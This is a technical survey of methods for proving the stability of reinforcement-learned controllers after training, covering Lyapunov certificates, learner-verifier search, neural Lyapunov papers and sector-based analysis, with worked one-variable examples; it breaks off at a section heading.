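# Attempts to certify the stability of reinforcement-learned controllers after training

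## What has to be proved about a controller that is already trained?

A controller is a rule that maps the state of a physical system (for a pendulum, its angle and speed) to an input such as a motor torque. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error. A program runs the system many times, usually in simulation, scores each run with a reward, and adjusts the parameters of a neural network (the policy) until the scores stop rising. The trained network may balance the pendulum in every run tried, but this does not prove that the controller is stable, because the runs cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting states.

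Post-hoc certification takes a trained network as a fixed controller and tries to prove that the system returns to its goal from every state in some region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, place such proofs within a wider effort to verify policies after training, which also covers collision avoidance and resistance to sensor noise. They point out that a policy can behave well at each step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound. A proof of stability therefore has to cover the controller and the system together.

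### Stability of the closed loop

Suppose the system moves from one time step to the next by x_next = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the input. If the controller always chooses u = π(x), the next state depends only on the current one, through the rule x_next = f(x, π(x)), which is called the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. For the pendulum, the intended equilibrium is upright and at rest, and by convention the coordinates put it at 0.

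That equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it meets two conditions. First, for every distance ε > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of the goal never move further than ε from it. Second, trajectories that start close enough must converge to the goal. Convergence alone would allow a loop in which the slightest push sends the pendulum through a full swing before it returns. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the goal. Its shape is usually unknown, so the practical question is how large a set of states one can prove belongs to it.

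The standard tool is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It assigns a number V(x) to each state, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and it falls along every trajectory, much as the energy of a pendulum falls under friction. For a system that moves in discrete steps the decrease condition is

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

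For a system in continuous time, where f gives the velocity of the state, the condition concerns the time derivative of V:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

These conditions involve at most one step (or one instant) of the system's motion, but checking them at every state proves something about trajectories of unlimited length, which makes the method attractive. Some variants have weaker requirements. Multi-step certificates may rise on single steps if a weighted average over several steps falls, and ranking supermartingales, used for systems with random disturbances, need only fall in expectation.

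A decrease throughout some region does not yet make the whole region safe, since a trajectory might leave it and enter states that nobody has checked. The remedy is to use a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. If the whole set lies inside the checked region, a trajectory could only leave it by raising V, which the decrease condition forbids. The largest such set is the usual certified region. Where the edge of the checked region cuts through a sublevel set, more care is necessary, because a discrete-time state can jump across the edge while V falls. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write g for the closed loop, B for a box around the goal and κ for a small positive rate, and require at every x in B that

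either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

The part of the box where V stays below ρ is then a certified region.

### What reinforcement learning optimises

Training does not ask for any of this. A reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the discounted sum of future rewards or, in the language of control, minimises a discounted cost:

J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γ ℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ² ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …

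Here ℓ is the cost of one step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a small γ favours policies that look only a few steps ahead. Even the optimal policy for the discounted cost stabilises the system only if γ is large enough.

The reason fits in a line of algebra. The total cost J from a state equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the total cost from the next state. Rearranged, this gives

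J(x_next) − J(x) = [(1 − γ) J(x) − ℓ(x, u)] / γ.

When the discount factor γ is 1, J, the total cost from the current state onward, falls at each step by the cost of that step. J therefore serves as a Lyapunov function as long as that cost is positive. When γ is below 1, J falls only at states where the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)J. The value function is the algorithm's estimate of J, so it is a natural first guess for a certificate, but it is not guaranteed to be one.

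Even for a small linear system, the controller that minimises the discounted cost may not stabilise the system. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x_next = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal controller stabilises it exactly when the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. Below that value, the optimal choice is to let the state grow, because discounting shrinks the later costs faster than growth enlarges them. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables that is stable without control (its eigenvalues are 0.97 and −0.97), but that the optimal controller makes unstable when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12.

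These discount factors are very small, and de Brusse and colleagues cite a theorem that the optimal linear controller does stabilise the system once γ is close enough to 1. The examples show that optimality does not guarantee stability, but they do not show that trained controllers are often unstable. However, the theorem does not cover a trained network, because the network is not exactly optimal. A policy can collect nearly all the available reward and still come to rest slightly beside the goal.

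### An example with one state variable

Suppose a system's state x is a single number that moves 20 per cent further from 0 at each step unless the controller acts, so x_next = 1.2x + u. The controller computes u = −0.7x, and the motor clips this to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. Near the goal, x = 0, the clipping has no effect and the loop is x_next = 0.5x. Once x exceeds 1/7 (about 0.143), the motor is at its limit and the loop becomes x_next = 1.2x − 0.1. The state still shrinks if x is below 0.5. At 0.5 the drift and the motor cancel, and above 0.5 the state grows without bound. The same holds for negative states with the signs reversed.

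The region of attraction is therefore |x| < 0.5. The function V(x) = x² decreases at every nonzero state in this region, and its sublevel sets are intervals around 0, so it certifies the whole region.

Networks easily acquire a small offset, because ordinary training doesn't force the output at the goal to be exactly zero. If the controller computes −0.7x + 0.01 before clipping, the loop near the goal becomes x_next = 0.5x + 0.01, which comes to rest at x = 0.02. The state 0 is no longer an equilibrium, because one step moves it to 0.01. Any function that is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere must rise on that step, so no Lyapunov function centred at 0 exists, whether quadratic or neural.

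Yet x² still falls wherever |x| lies between 0.02 and 0.5, and a state that enters the interval |x| ≤ 0.02 stays there. For most purposes this controller is as good as the first. One could center the certificate on the true resting point, 0.02. The function (x − 0.02)² falls at every other state with |x| < 0.5, but its largest sublevel set within that range runs only from −0.46 to 0.5. The states between −0.5 and −0.46 also converge, but the certificate misses them because its sublevel sets are symmetric about 0.02.

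Many papers avoid the difficulty by assumption. Long and colleagues assume that the policy outputs zero at the goal, as do Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. If somebody else trained the controller, this assumption needs to be checked before any search begins.

### The search for a certificate

In one dimension a person can guess V. For a network with hundreds of units and a state with several variables, most methods loop between a program that proposes a certificate (the learner) and one that tests it (the verifier). Chen and colleagues use this loop on a fixed controller to find a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. With two state variables, P has three free numbers.

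1. The learner holds a finite list of sample states. Each sample yields one linear inequality on the entries of P, namely that V must not rise from that state to the next. The learner picks a matrix near the centre of the set that satisfies all the inequalities.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for the state at which V rises most in one step.
3. If even the largest change is negative, V falls everywhere in the region and the proof is complete.
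4. Otherwise the state with the largest change is a counterexample. It joins the list, and its inequality removes the matrix just tried along with a good share of the untested ones. The learner then proposes again.

Of the two programs, only the verifier provides a proof. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) distinguishes the learner, which considers finitely many points, from the verifier, which works over a continuous domain. The learner alone would provide only statistical evidence from sampled points. Chen and colleagues also show that their loop stops after finitely many rounds if the set of valid matrices has some volume, so that a slight change to a valid matrix leaves it valid.

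Verifiers come in three kinds. Satisfiability solvers treat verification as a logic problem. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) use a solver called dReal to search for a state, outside a tiny neighbourhood of the goal, at which V ≤ 0 or the time derivative of V is ≥ 0. If dReal proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold. Because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, a counterexample may be spurious, but a "no solution" result is reliable. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses solvers of the same family to decide whether a given network is a Lyapunov function for a given system.

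Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For each unit, a variable with the value 0 or 1 records whether the unit is on or off, and the rest of the network is then linear. Chen and colleagues encode the network and the system in this way and use an optimisation program to compute the largest rise of V exactly.

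Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. The program alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, bounds the expression being checked above and below by linear functions over a box of states. If the lower bound is enough to determine the expression's sign, the program needs no further work on that box. Otherwise, it splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, when the time runs out, "unknown". All three approaches are limited because verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note, and in the worst case the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network.

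Verifiers also have trouble close to the goal, where V and its change both shrink to zero and rounding errors can obscure their signs. Most methods therefore exclude a ball around the goal from the check. In the example with the offset, excluding a ball of radius 0.05 would let x² pass the check, although the loop never comes to rest at 0. Such a check proves that trajectories reach the ball, but not what they do inside it. Chen and colleagues choose a ball small enough that the closed loop is linear within it, and use the eigenvalues to determine stability there. Chang and colleagues regard deviations within the ball as physically insignificant.

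### What changes during the search

In post-hoc certification, the learner can change only V. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the learner has to reshape V so that it decreases at that state too. If the state does not lead to the goal, reshaping V cannot help, and the region has to shrink to exclude that state.

Joint training uses the same loop but also changes the controller. In the method of Chang and colleagues, the learner adjusts the parameters of V and the controller together, by gradient descent on a measure of how badly the sampled states violate the conditions. When a counterexample is found, training can therefore change where the closed loop goes from that state. The final proof is of the same kind, but it applies to a different controller from the original. The success of joint training is therefore no evidence of whether the original controller had a certificate.

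### Four outcomes

An attempt to certify a fixed controller may produce a large certified region, as in the example, where x² certifies all of |x| < 0.5. A certified region is large if it covers much of the region of attraction, which simulation can estimate, or much of the range in which the system has to operate.

An attempt at certification may also end with a small certified region, either because the controller's region of attraction is small or because the method is coarse. An engineer who analysed the example only where the motor is not at its limit would certify |x| ≤ 1/7, which is less than a third of the true region.

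If the search finds no certificate, the controller may still be stable. A counterexample rules out only one candidate V, and an "unknown" from the verifier means that it ran out of time. When the learner of Chen and colleagues has no candidate matrix left, they have proved that no quadratic function works on the chosen region. A function of another form, or a smaller region, might still work.

Mathematicians have found stable systems for which very large families of functions fail. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) presents a system that converges to 0 from every starting state and has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) writes it out as

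ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y,

and rules out ratios of polynomials as well. The obstacle is fast growth far from the goal. From a start with y = 10, x grows about 800-fold before it decays. The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves stability at once, but a search through polynomials would never come across it. That obstacle disappears in a bounded region around the goal, where polynomials suffice for every polynomial system that converges exponentially fast near its equilibrium. Slower convergence brings the problem back. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) constructs a stable system with two variables for which no real-analytic Lyapunov function exists on any neighbourhood of the goal, however small. Networks of tanh units, a common choice for neural certificates, are real-analytic, so they fail there too unless the method excludes a ball around the goal.

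Finally, the controller may really be unstable. Proving this requires separate evidence, such as an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1 in the linearised closed loop, or a proof that some trajectories starting arbitrarily close to the goal stay away from it. If the gain in the example drops from 0.7 to 0.1, the loop near the goal becomes x_next = 1.1x, and the state moves away from the goal unless it starts at 0.

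## What did the neural Lyapunov papers of 2018 to 2021 find for given controllers?

From 2018 on, several groups trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions for standard control problems. Few of them worked with a fixed controller, and hardly any with one that came from reinforcement learning. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) used a fixed controller, but it was linear and computed from a formula. Chang and colleagues, whose learner and verifier appeared in the previous section, started from a linear controller and changed it during the search. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) comes closest to testing an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy, in one panel of a figure.

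### A fixed linear controller for the pendulum

Richards and colleagues simulated a pendulum driven by a motor with limited torque. The controller multiplies the angle and the speed by fixed gains, and the motor clips the result to its range. The gains come from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for a linear model with quadratic cost, calculated as if the torque had no limit. Because the torque is limited, the motor cannot recover the pendulum once it leans too far, so the region of attraction is a bounded area around the upright state. They point out that the method would also apply to a policy from reinforcement learning, but they did not try one.

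The LQR calculation also yields a quadratic certificate, xᵀPx. Its sublevel sets are ellipses, and the true region of attraction is not an ellipse, so part of the region always stays outside the certificate. A neural network can take on more shapes, but an arbitrary network need not be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Richards and colleagues solved this problem by construction. Their candidate is

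V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x),

the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ. This sum is never negative, and it is zero only where all the outputs are zero. It remains to make sure that this happens at the goal state 0 and nowhere else.

They do so layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function, with no constant added, so an input of zero gives an output of zero. For the activation they use tanh or a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero), because both are zero only at zero. This rules out the ordinary ReLU. The matrix has the form

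W = [ GᵀG + ηI ; H ],

where the semicolon means that the block H stands below the other one and η is a small positive number. All eigenvalues of the upper block are at least η, so it cannot send a nonzero vector to zero, whatever values training gives to G. The block H is free. This design means that a layer can be wider than the one before it but never narrower. In return, V is positive away from the goal for every setting of the parameters, and only the decrease condition needs checking.

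The certified region then grows in rounds:

1. Find the largest level c for which V falls throughout the set V(x) ≤ c. This set is the current certified region.
2. Sample states from a larger set, V(x) ≤ αc with α above 1, and simulate the closed loop from each for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state "safe" if its trajectory ends in the certified region, since it is bound to converge from there. Label the others "unsafe".
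4. Adjust the network by gradient descent so that V is below 1 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. Add a heavy penalty (a weight of 1000 in the experiment) wherever V rises at a safe state.
5. Return to the beginning with the new V.

Training thus becomes a classification problem, and the controller stays fixed. A state that needs more steps than the simulation allows is temporarily labeled unsafe. Such wrong labels may slow the growth, but they can't produce a false proof, because the first step checks the decrease condition independently of the labels.

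That check uses a grid of states. ΔV(x) is the change in V over one step from x. If ΔV varies by at most L per unit of distance (L is called a Lipschitz constant), every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and ΔV is below −Lτ at every grid point, then ΔV is also negative everywhere between the grid points. With a correct L, this margin makes the check a proof, unlike a sampled check without a margin. Chang and colleagues undersell it when they describe it as checking relaxed conditions through sampling.

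The one-variable example from the previous section, with V(x) = x², shows how the margin limits a proof. ΔV varies by at most about 0.21 per unit of x within the region of attraction, |x| < 0.5. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, no state is further than 0.005 from a grid point, so the margin is about 0.001. The test succeeds at every grid point from 0.04 to 0.49. It fails at 0.5, the edge of the region, and from 0 to 0.03, where V is so flat that it cannot fall by the margin. A proof on this grid therefore covers almost the whole region, but a small neighbourhood of the goal needs a separate argument. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which the pendulum has only two.

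Richards and colleagues used a network with three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds of ten gradient steps each, the certified region had grown to cover most of the region of attraction, which they estimated by simulating the closed loop from every grid state. The LQR ellipse covered less, as did a degree-six polynomial found by sum-of-squares (SOS) programming, a method that proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They give no percentages for any of the three, but they plot the network's share and describe it as approaching 1, and they describe the SOS region only as small.

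The SOS candidate was at a disadvantage, however, because SOS programming needs polynomial dynamics and clipping the torque is not a polynomial operation. Richards and colleagues therefore computed the candidate for a pendulum without a torque limit, replacing the sine of the angle with a Taylor polynomial, and then tested it on the pendulum with the limit. A poor result was to be expected, and we can't infer from it how an SOS method that accounts for the limit would perform.

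The certified region can also shrink from one round to the next, typically because the decrease condition fails close to the goal. Mehrjou, Ghavamzadeh and Schölkopf (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Redesign*, saw this when they ran the algorithm on their own pendulum, again starting with a clipped LQR controller. They reduced the fluctuations by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the new V(x) towards V_old(x_next), the value that the previous network assigns to the state one step later. A state has V_old(x_next) ≤ c exactly when the next state is in the old region. This is true of every state already in the old region, so the target can only enlarge the region.

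Mehrjou and colleagues alternated between estimating the region of attraction of a fixed controller and changing the controller to enlarge that region. After seven changes, the region filled 35.68 per cent of the domain when they used their estimator and 27.50 per cent when they used the older one. These figures describe two different final controllers, each produced by its own series of changes, so they do not measure the relative quality of the two certificates. Between changes, while the controller was fixed, the estimate approached the true region each time. Both groups therefore found that a neural certificate can follow the region of attraction quite closely for a clipped linear controller with two state variables.

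### Changing the controller along with the certificate

Chang and colleagues put no special structure into the network. Their candidate is an ordinary tanh network with random initial parameters, and training has to make it positive as well as decreasing. For N sampled states, they minimise the Lyapunov risk,

(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, u(xᵢ))) ] + V(0)².

The risk is above zero if V is negative or rising at any sample, or if V(0) differs from zero. Any true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but a risk of zero does not by itself prove that V is a Lyapunov function. The function that is zero everywhere also has a risk of zero, as does one that violates these conditions only between samples.

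The proof has to come from the solver dReal. In full, the falsification constraint that describes a counterexample is

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) ≥ 0.

The inequality with ε excludes a ball of radius √ε around the goal from the check. The final ε was 0.04 for the pendulum, which gives a radius of 0.2, and 0.01 for the three other benchmarks, which gives 0.1. For one of these, a balancing arm with two links, the checked domain has a radius of 0.5, so the excluded ball is a fifth as wide as the domain. The exclusion guards against numerical error, but with an unstructured network the conditions would usually fail very close to the goal even in exact arithmetic. This is because a smooth function that is zero at the goal and positive around it must be flat there, and gradient descent achieves this only approximately. Trajectories that reach the ball may leave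 it, but they cannot leave the smallest sublevel set that contains it, provided that this set lies within the checked domain.

Chang and colleagues start the controller from the LQR gains because, they say, random initial gains make it hard to find a good controller. They report that the final region of attraction was 300 to 600 per cent larger than the LQR one. On the pendulum, the Lyapunov conditions hold up to a distance of 6 from the goal. They compare this with an LQR ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1 and an SOS ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

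The distance of 6 is the size of the domain in which the conditions hold. The certified region is the largest sublevel set inside that domain and may be much smaller. Going by the diameters, the LQR ellipse has an area of about 0.5 and the SOS ellipse about 1.6, yet Chang and colleagues call the LQR region larger if one ignores the linearisation error. They also report that the SOS function passed the solver's complete check and that many simulated trajectories escaped from the SOS region. These statements cannot both be true for the same controller and the same sublevel set, because no trajectory can escape from a sublevel set on which V is proved to decrease.

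The enlargement is also hard to use as evidence about fixed controllers because both the controller and the certificate changed, from an LQR controller with a quadratic certificate to a new controller with a neural one. Some of the gain may come from the certificate alone, since Richards and colleagues showed that a neural certificate can cover a larger region than a quadratic one for the same controller. The change of controller probably contributed too. When Chang and colleagues added a term to the risk that ties the growth of V to the distance from the goal, the region grew and training produced a different controller.

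In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the neural network is mainly the certificate, V. Chang and colleagues note that the controller was "almost always linear in practice". A linear pendulum controller has only two gains, and all the difficulty of verification comes from V and the physics. The results therefore don't show whether the same solver could verify a policy network of the size typical in reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues published proofs for neural controllers in 2021, but they too trained the controller and certificate together.

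Even with linear controllers, the solver dReal was nearing its limits. Training and checking took about 250 times as long for the two-link arm, which has four state variables, as for the pendulum, which has two. For the arm and for a ducted fan (a hovering aircraft model with six state variables), Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions at the end to avoid numerical problems in the solver. They report checking the unrelaxed conditions for only two benchmarks, the pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, which also has two state variables.

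### A theorem that tolerates some violations

Chang and Gao moved to the usual setting of reinforcement learning, in which the program can run the system but has no equations for it. Their method, POLYC, extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO scores every action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. POLYC replaces the advantage A by

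(1 − β) A + β min(0, −V̇),

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes and β sets the weights. An action that makes V rise loses points, and one that makes V fall gets no bonus. The program learns V, the "Lyapunov critic", at the same time by minimising the Lyapunov risk, with no access to the reward. This is joint training, although the paper also contains one experiment on a policy trained without a critic.

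Without equations, V̇ has to be estimated from observed transitions by dividing the change in V between two consecutive states by the time between them. No verifier can work from such data alone. Chang and Gao acknowledge that they cannot certify a Lyapunov function in the standard sense, and instead use a weaker notion, the almost-Lyapunov function, which may fail to decrease on small parts of the state space.

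The notion comes from Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*. They consider the band of states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, where c₁ is positive, so that the band surrounds the goal without containing it. Fix a rate a > 0. A state in the band counts as violating if

V̇(x) ≥ −aV(x),

which includes states where V falls, but too slowly. The violating states may form many separate patches. The theorem requires V̇ to stay below ac₁ throughout the band, so that V never rises fast, and it requires that the system stand still nowhere in the band. If each patch then has a volume of at most ε, and ε is below a threshold that depends on the system, every trajectory that starts slightly inside the outer edge stays inside it and eventually satisfies

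V(x) ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε.

Here n is the number of state variables, and h and g are constants for which Liu and colleagues give formulas. Trajectories thus converge to a neighbourhood of the goal, though not necessarily to the goal itself.

The proof uses the fact that V̇ changes gradually from state to state, so if V rises at some state, it also rises at every state within a certain radius. When a trajectory passes through such states, the points within this radius of its path form a tube that lies entirely within one patch of states where V rises. Because the system never stands still, the tube's volume keeps growing and would soon exceed that of a small patch. The trajectory therefore has to leave the patch before the rise in V can outweigh the fall on the way in and out.

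In an example by Liu and colleagues, trajectories spiral into the goal except in a disc of radius 0.01 centred on (0.8, 0), where the motion is distorted. V = x₁² + x₂² rises at a rate of about 0.013 at the centre of the disc and falls at about 1.3 just outside it. A trajectory crosses the disc quickly, and V soon loses the small amount it gained.

The requirement that the system have no resting points is essential. At a resting point V̇ is zero rather than negative, so the point is a violation, and a trajectory that starts there stays forever, however small the patch around it. Chang and Gao omit this requirement when they restate the theorem. It matters for a trained policy, which may come to rest beside the goal or hold the pendulum at an angle where the motor's torque cancels gravity. On a plot of V̇, such a resting point could look like a single harmless violation.

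To apply the theorem, Chang and Gao divide the state space into cells and estimate V̇ at the centre of each. They propose choosing the cell size from the Lipschitz constant of V̇, which would make the check a proof of the kind described above for grids. But that constant depends on the system's equations, which the program does not have. With an estimated constant, the check only samples the state space and may miss a violation between two cell centres. The threshold for ε depends on similar constants, such as the lowest speed of the system in the band. Chang and Gao report neither the threshold nor the volume of the patches, and judge by eye that the violations are sparse enough.

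Liu and colleagues point out that random sampling can at least bound the total volume of the violating states. If 10,000 states drawn uniformly at random all satisfy the condition, we can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 0.05 per cent of all states violate it. This is useful evidence, but we can't conclude anything about stability from it without the threshold.

### Four candidates for pendulum policies

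In their pendulum figure, Chang and Gao apply this check to four pairs of policy and candidate. Grey dots mark the cells where V falls fast enough, and red dots mark those where it does not. Chang and Gao describe the number of red dots in each case only in words.

| Panel | Policy | Candidate V | Violations | Region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | POLYC | Critic learned with the policy | A few, near the centre | Yes |
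| (b) | Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) | Critic learned with the policy | Sparse, but more than in (a) near the goal | Yes, without the innermost sublevel set |
| (c) | Standard PPO | Network fitted to the policy | Many more | No |
| (d) | POLYC, as in (a) | Quadratic function from LQR | Too many for the condition | No |

LAC, an earlier method, derives its critic from a cost that measures distance from the goal. Panel (c) shows the attempt to certify stability after training. Chang and Gao conclude that stability is hard to enforce without a Lyapunov critic.

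Panels (a) and (d) are a good reason to be cautious about that conclusion. They show the same policy with two candidates, one that passes the check and one that fails badly, so a failed candidate may reflect the choice of V rather than the behaviour of the policy. The figure shows only one candidate for the PPO policy. The case for blaming the policy would be stronger if other networks also failed on it, or if there were direct evidence that it does not settle at the goal. Chang and Gao reason similarly about LAC. They note that its controller stabilised the pendulum in every sampled run, and suggest that a better certificate may exist.

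The trajectories that Chang and Gao plot do differ between the policies. POLYC and LAC bring the pendulum upright without letting it fall, whereas the policies from PPO and from soft actor-critic (SAC, another standard algorithm) sometimes let it drop through the lowest point and swing it up on the other side. The pendulum still reaches the top, so this is not instability, but it makes the certificate harder to find. V has to decrease along such a trajectory even while the pendulum moves away from the upright position, so sublevel sets that cover these states must have a complicated shape. A region small enough to exclude the swings would avoid the problem, but for the PPO policy they could not find any region on which the condition held.

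The search may also have failed because the controller settles at a small offset from the goal, which rules out a Lyapunov function centred on the goal. An almost-Lyapunov function could still work, but only if the resting point lies within the neighbourhood of the goal that its band leaves out. It is unknown whether the PPO policy had such an offset, so this experiment, like other searches that find no certificate, leaves the controller's stability open. It also tested only one policy on one benchmark with two state variables.

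### Path tracking and the quadrotor

On the larger benchmarks, Chang and Gao compare how well the policies perform, and they look for certificates only where training had produced a Lyapunov critic. One task is to steer a car along a path, and its four state variables are the target speed, the actual speed, the error in angle and the distance from the path. All the methods, including PPO and SAC, learned to follow the training path. The POLYC policy also did well on a path not used in training. Chang and Gao attribute this to the policy's region of attraction, where the almost-Lyapunov conditions passed their check. They report that the LAC critic did not yield such a region.

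That explanation is plausible, because a controller with a large region of attraction can recover from the bigger errors that an unfamiliar bend causes. But they did not isolate the effect. Nobody fitted a certificate to the PPO or SAC policies afterwards, so these might have had large regions too.

The quadrotor has twelve state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change) and four inputs, the speeds of its rotors. POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path, while LAC did not produce a working controller. Chang and Gao report that the almost-Lyapunov conditions hold within a level set that they draw. But even a coarse grid over twelve variables, with ten cells per axis, has 10¹² cells, too many to sample one by one. The check can therefore have covered only a tiny part of the state space, which makes its result weaker than the one for the pendulum. There is again no certificate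 for a standard policy to compare it with.

They also trained two simulated walking robots, whose task is to move forward fast rather than reach a resting state. For these robots, the critic only encouraged an upright posture, so the experiments provide no evidence about convergence to a goal.

### Learning the certificate from older data

POLYC has to learn its critic from fresh trajectories of the current policy, because each update of the policy changes the closed loop and with it V̇. This wastes data. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction by letting the candidate depend on the action as well as the state. For a recorded transition from state s to state s′ under action a, they estimate its rate of change as

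[ L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a) ] / Δt,

where L is now the candidate and π is the current policy. The recorded transition remains valid whichever policy chose the action a, because it reflects only the physics. The current policy comes in only through the action that it would take at s′. In principle, this would also suit post-hoc certification, since one could hold π fixed and fit L to old recordings from other policies. Gill and Constantiescu did not try this. They trained L together with the policy, in one version based on SAC and another based on PPO.

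They also require L to fall at some minimum rate μ. The training loss then can't reach zero, because L is already at its minimum at the goal and can't fall further there. To judge stability, they therefore go back to the loss without μ and treat a value of zero as a certificate. But a loss of zero on recorded data only checks the sampled points, so, like a Lyapunov risk of zero, it is not a proof.

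On the pendulum, with ten random seeds, the SAC version reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. Gill and Constantiescu then marked the states where each candidate rose along simulated trajectories. Their own candidate rose least often, and those of POLYC and LAC rose much more often. In the earlier figure, by contrast, POLYC had only a few violations. The two tests sample different states and perhaps follow different lengths of training, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but the few violations in panel (a) may not be typical of POLYC. In the sample runs, the SAC and LAC policies also settled further from upright than the other two, which suggests an offset at the goal.

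Gill and Constantiescu write that their candidate would have the largest region of attraction if the almost-Lyapunov conditions were validated, but they did not validate them. They acknowledge that the method "currently lacks theoretical support". On a simulated quadrotor with a state of 13 numbers, the PPO version followed a reference trajectory more accurately than POLYC, and plain PPO had the largest errors. The two researchers did not look for a certificate for the plain PPO policy.

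## How large are the regions that convex and mixed-integer methods certify for fixed neural controllers?

Control theorists can also certify a fixed controller without training a neural certificate. They replace the controller's network with a simpler description that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. The search for a quadratic Lyapunov function then becomes a convex problem, which a solver can solve without getting stuck in a local optimum. A related approach keeps the exact network and uses mixed-integer programming to compare it with a controller that has already been proved stable.

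Both approaches have produced proofs for networks of 64 to 100 neurons. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, certified two controllers from reinforcement learning. One controls a pendulum, and its certified region reaches at most 42 degrees from upright. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certified a network trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and their proof covers the whole region where its reference controller operates. Neither group reports what share of the simulated region of attraction its proof covers.

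### Two lines around a neuron

A tanh neuron turns its input v into the output w = tanh(v). The curve passes through zero with slope 1 and then flattens. As long as |v| stays below some limit v̄, the curve lies between the line w = v and the flatter line w = αv, where

α = tanh(v̄) / v̄.

The wedge between the two lines is called a sector. The lower slope α is 0.997 for v̄ = 0.1, so the neuron is almost linear. The slope falls to 0.76 for v̄ = 1 and to 0.2 for v̄ = 5. It is 0 without a limit on the input.

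The inequality (w − αv)(v − w) ≥ 0 describes the sector, because the two factors have the same sign exactly when w lies between the lines w = αv and w = v. It is called a quadratic constraint because its left side is quadratic in v and w. The rest of the analysis uses only this inequality and ignores the exact shape of the curve.

The same reasoning applies to a clipped motor. In the earlier example, the system is x_next = 1.2x + u, and the motor clips the command v = −0.7x to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. If |v| stays below v̄, and v̄ is at least 0.1, the sector's lower slope is α = 0.1/v̄. The weakest control inside the sector is u = −0.7αx, so one step multiplies the state by at most 1.2 − 0.7α. If this factor is below 1, x² decreases.

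| Limit v̄ on the command | States covered | Lower slope α | Largest factor per step | Does x² fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 0.143 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | up to 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.3 | up to 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.967 | Yes |
| 0.4 | up to 0.571 | 0.25 | 1.025 | No |
| None | all | 0 | 1.2 | No |

A higher limit covers more states but also widens the sector, which eventually contains a control too weak to stabilise the system. Here that happens at v̄ = 0.35, which corresponds to |x| = 0.5, the true edge of the region of attraction. In this example, with one neuron and one state variable, using the sector therefore doesn't shrink the region that can be certified. A limit of 0.4 fails because it covers states that diverge. With no limit, the sector includes the case where the motor is switched off, and the analysis cannot certify any region, however small.

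Overestimating the range of v makes the certified region smaller. If a coarse calculation puts that range at twice its true size, the sector becomes too wide at |x| = 0.25 instead of 0.5, which halves the certified region for the same controller.

### From one neuron to a semidefinite program

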